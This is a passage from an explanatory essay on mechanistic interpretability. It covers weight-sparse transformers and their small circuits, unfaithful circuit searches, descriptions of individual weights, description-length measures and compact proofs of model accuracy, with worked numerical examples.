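| Neurons removed with the help of balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
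| Features removed by a person | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Here the features were sparse, a person could interpret them, and removing them changed the classifier's behaviour in the intended way. Marks and colleagues couldn't interpret the neurons well enough to choose by hand which ones to remove, so they chose them automatically using balanced data. Removing these neurons worked much worse than removing the features, even though the person who chose the features had no balanced data.

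The experiment used one small language model with a bias that the researchers had introduced themselves, so we can't assume that the method would work as well on a larger model with a subtler bias. The person could also have missed another feature that had absorbed some information about gender and still improved the classifier considerably. There is much less room for error when a feature is meant to flag every harmful request, because any request it misses will go unnoticed.

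## Small circuits and short descriptions of neural networks

Someone who understands every autoencoder feature behind a prediction may still face complicated connections between them. Researchers measure this complexity by the size of a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that suffices for some behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits built from autoencoder features can have thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections. To find smaller circuits, they trained language models in which almost every weight is zero.

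### Forcing weights to zero

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models, and were trained to predict Python code. A transformer stores a long list of numbers for each token, and each position in the list is called a channel. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of neurons transform the information at each token. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel.

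After each training step, Gao and colleagues keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero at the end.

Sparser weights made the models worse at predicting code. Wider models with the same number of non-zero weights predicted code better and had smaller circuits. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

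### Finding the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task they searched for the smallest sufficient set of nodes. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The search works as follows:

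1. Give each node a number, and keep the node only if its number is positive.
2. Freeze every other node at its average activation over the training text, so that it carries no information about the current input.
3. Adjust the numbers to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for each node kept.
4. Change how many nodes remain until the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15.

The number of nodes is a count, so it has no slope, and step 3 uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. A loss of 0.15 means that the circuit gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 86% (e^−0.15).

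Gao and colleagues then compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The circuits were also necessary, since freezing only their nodes severely damaged performance.

### How a model closes a string

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It starts with two neurons in an early layer. One is positive on any opening quote and so detects quotes. The other is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one, so its sign shows the type of quote.

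An attention layer then carries the type to the end of the string. Each earlier token i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the current token has a query q. The layer outputs a weighted average of the values:

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = e^(qkᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(qkⱼ)

The circuit uses the quote detector as the key and the quote type as the value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 1, the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens, and the value is 2 at a double quote, −2 at a single quote and 0 elsewhere. The opening quote then gets 94% of the attention weight, so the output is about 1.9 if it is a double quote and about −1.9 if it is a single quote. A positive output favours a closing double quote, and a negative output favours a closing single quote.

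This explanation covers every step from the input to the answer. However, the circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the attention channels to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not.

### Counting brackets by averaging

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold, whereas a person would count how many brackets are still open.

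Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, its average is 0.1 for a flat list with one opening bracket and 0.2 for a nested list with two, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model classifies it as flat.

Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Longer lists also fooled dense models of similar ability. These successful predictions are better evidence of understanding than a low edge count, because someone with a wrong account of the circuit would probably have predicted something else.

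Gao and colleagues checked only three of the 20 circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple. They spent about a day on each, which included removing unnecessary nodes that the search had left in. For the other 17 tasks, the evidence is mainly circuit size, which they call only a proxy for interpretability. No independent readers tried to use the explanations.

They also made a first attempt to apply the method to an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote after a double one. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

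### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

A search that rewards small circuits can find one that gives the right answers by a different method than the model uses. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some did, and the reduction was smaller.

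Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, where the correct words were "he" and "she", needed about ten. The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so the search must have built the circuit by choosing which parts to remove.

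A circuit can also fail on inputs that the full model handles correctly. In another task, the model read sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and had to continue with "him". In all the examples used to find circuits, the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first person's sex or by taking the opposite of the second person's. When both people were of the same sex, the full model gave the correct word an average probability of 81%, but many circuits gave it a probability near zero.

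Most of these circuits came from a harsher procedure, which set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values. Drori acknowledges that using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have had about 100 nodes. The results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training. They also show that a small, readable circuit is not necessarily faithful to the model, so researchers should test whether the two respond in the same way to new kinds of input.

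Cross-layer transcoders have a related problem. These are networks trained to imitate a model's computation using sparse features that can act on several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that a transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones. Its outputs still match the model's, but it misrepresents how the model computes them.

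Whether one circuit counts as simpler than another can also depend on whether size is measured in weights or nodes. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from vision transformers after training. The circuits for recognising a class of image then contained about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes than the dense model's circuits, which used 15% of all nodes.

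Deleting weights automatically reduces the number of edges, even if the same nodes take part, which may explain part of Gao and colleagues' 16-fold reduction. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks. A model that is sparse during training can learn to use fewer nodes, whereas Zhang removed weights from models that had already learned to use many.

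### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when each weight matters, so they don't need to choose a task. They set one weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short test for these tokens, such as "the word is 'import' or 'from'".

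They score the test by restoring the weight only where the test applies. This restoration must recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, while restoring the weight everywhere else must recover at most 25%. The test may apply to no more than half of the text, which rules out descriptions that cover almost everything. It must also keep working on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
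|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture, so they provide the fairest comparison. The sparse one has about six times the share of describable weights. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%. Most non-zero weights still have no reliable description, perhaps because the tests can refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning.

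No people took part in the scoring. As with features, knowing when a weight matters doesn't reveal what it does, so someone could have a correct description of every weight and still be unable to work out the model's answer.

### When a sparser code needs more bits

Nodes, edges and active features are different units, and none of them includes the cost of learning what the parts mean. Description length converts everything to bits. Imagine sending a network's activations to someone else with a sparse autoencoder. The sender first transmits the dictionary, which lists the direction of each feature, and then says for each activation which features are active and how strongly. Leaving out the dictionary, the cost per activation is roughly

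L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the number of features in the dictionary and B is the number of bits for the strength of one feature. Choosing one feature out of D takes log₂ D bits.

Suppose two codes reconstruct the activations equally well, B is 4, and describing each feature in the dictionary takes 100 bits.

| | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 16 | 256 |
| Active features per activation | 4 | 2 |
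| Bits per activation | 4 × (4 + 4) = 32 | 2 × (4 + 8) = 24 |
| Bits for the dictionary | 1,600 | 25,600 |
| Total for 1,000 activations | 33,600 | 49,600 |

Code 2 is sparser, but its dictionary is larger, so its total description is shorter only after 3,000 activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, ignore the dictionary because its share of the total length is negligible for a very large dataset. That is reasonable for a computer, which receives the dictionary once, but less so for a person, who has to learn what the features mean and may only ever look at a few dozen activations.

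Extreme sparsity makes descriptions longer, even without counting the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider an autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active per token, and 7 bits for the strength of each active feature. It needs about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 activations directly. The sparsest alternative would have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active at a time, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (They give 13,993 because they multiply by the 7 bits for strength instead of adding them.) The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, because its reconstruction is imperfect.

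They also trained autoencoders on handwritten digits. Among those with equal reconstruction error, the sparsest had features that resembled whole digits, and the least sparse had features for tiny fragments. The one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which can be combined into many digits. This result is intuitive, but the researchers judged for themselves that strokes are more meaningful.

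### Splitting and absorbing concepts

Description length can also discourage an autoencoder from splitting concepts unnecessarily. Suppose two independent concepts are each present on 10% of tokens, and thus together on 1%. An autoencoder can have a feature for each concept, or three features that are never active together: first concept only, second concept only, and both. Splitting always lowers L0, here from 0.20 to 0.19. But a feature that is active with probability p costs

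H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token. Two features cost 2H(0.1) = 0.938 bits, while three cost 2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954. If the concepts occurred together on 8% of tokens instead, the three features would cost only 0.685 bits, and it would make sense to have a feature for the combination.

Description length is less helpful against feature absorption. In the earlier example, where the general concept occurs on 10% of tokens and the special case on 2%, coding the two features separately takes H(0.1) + H(0.02) = 0.610 bits, while the absorbed code takes H(0.08) + H(0.02) = 0.544 bits. Minimizing description length therefore leads to absorption, just as minimizing L0 does.

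Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a code that encodes the special case only when the general concept is present. This takes H(0.1) + 0.1 × H(0.2) = 0.541 bits. It always takes fewer bits than the absorbed code, but here the difference is less than 1%, so a small difference in reconstruction error could easily outweigh this advantage.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

A short explanation scores well on description length even if it is wrong, unless the score also penalises its errors. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) penalises errors by using an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. It scores the proof by its length, measured in arithmetic operations, and by how close the bound is to the model's real accuracy.

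"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copy the number that gets the most attention.

A proof that uses no explanation of the model has to test all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, but one that uses the model's structure can test far fewer. Gross and colleagues show that if a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. Shorter proofs also use the attention pattern. They group small numbers together and assume the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover.

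| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Test inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third is another 16 times shorter but weakens it much more. Among proofs that simplified the attention pattern in the same way, the guarantee was stronger for models that fitted the simplification more closely. A more faithful explanation therefore gives a stronger guarantee even when the proof length stays the same.

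Drori's nonsense circuit could not pass such a test if the proof had to cover the whole model, because the proof would have to allow for the worst possible effect of the parts that the search removed. Allowing for the worst case can also give a good explanation a poor score. Small errors in several parts of a network may cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for them adding up unless someone can show why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason. When they simplified each matrix behind the attention pattern separately, the resulting guarantee was worthless, although the actual error was small.

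Their models also had only one attention layer and no neurons, and it is unclear whether the method would work for a large language model. Even a short proof with a strong guarantee would mainly be evidence that the explanation is accurate and concise, because nobody measured whether people understood it.

### The cost of relating parts to human concepts

A 2026 proposal includes the reader in the description length. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, distinguish a model's structure, meaning its parts and how they connect, from what the parts compute. An explanation based on the structure has to agree with one based on the observed behaviour, and it must be detailed enough to reconstruct each part it explains to within a chosen tolerance. Among the explanations that meet these conditions, they prefer the one with the lowest

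L = L_rep + L_int

L_rep is the number of bits needed to specify the wiring and the parts. L_int measures how much it takes to relate what the parts compute to concepts people understand.

Researchers can reorganise a model into simpler parts without changing what it computes. By the framework's parsimony criterion, this improves the explanation only if L_rep falls by at least as much as L_int rises. Suppose a component that takes 1,000 bits to describe is replaced by five smaller ones that take 100 bits each, plus 150 bits for the wiring between them. L_rep falls by 350 bits. If relating the new parts to human concepts raises L_int by 400 bits, the explanation has become worse.

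A computer can calculate L_rep, but L_int depends on the reader, and Gauderis and colleagues give no way to measure it without people. They suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. They prove that compression with such a code always improves the explanation, but the proof assumes that the code ranks models in the same order as people would. That assumption still needs to be tested, and the paper's main text contains no experiments.

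Gauderis and colleagues expect it to hold because of a conjecture from earlier work by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the weak principle of explanatory optimism. The conjecture is roughly that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system with the right kind of knowledge. The intuition is that a successful model exploits real regularities in its task, and that people often have concepts for the same regularities. Gauderis and colleagues state that none of their formal results assume the conjecture is true.

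### Short descriptions in unfamiliar terms

The quote detector, the pen strokes and the attention to larger numbers all fit the conjecture, but people already knew how to solve these tasks and had words for the relevant concepts. The conjecture is most useful for tasks where a network has learned something that people don't know, and those are also the tasks where it is most doubtful.

The bracket circuit solves a simple task using the average density of opening brackets, which programmers don't normally think about. Its central channel distinguishes flat from nested lists in short examples, so "nesting depth" seems an obvious name for it. But a reader who assumed the model used nesting depth would make wrong predictions about long lists. People can understand average bracket density once someone explains it, so the circuit doesn't refute the conjecture.

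A rule can be short and still make no sense to the people who need it. Suppose a network diagnoses a disease whenever a patient has an odd number of ten possible symptoms. This rule fits in one sentence, but expressing it as if-then rules about which symptoms are present or absent takes 512 rules with ten conditions each. A doctor could easily apply the one-sentence version, but has no medical concept that groups these patients together, and so can't judge whether the rule is sensible.

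The number of bits doesn't capture this difference, because pointing to one of 25,000 features in a dictionary takes about 15 bits whether the feature stands for rice or for a pattern that nobody has a word for. A short description made of familiar concepts can also be hard to use, as students found with the recursive definition of "ancestor".

The results for individual weights offer some support for the conjecture, which concerns only important behaviour. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects had reliable descriptions, a higher share than among non-zero weights in general. But a language model wrote these descriptions and a program checked them. To test the conjecture itself, people would have to predict what a network does on new inputs, using explanations that are equally faithful but differ in length. Some tasks should be ones that the network does better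 than any person, so that researchers can't choose a circuit that matches a solution they already know.
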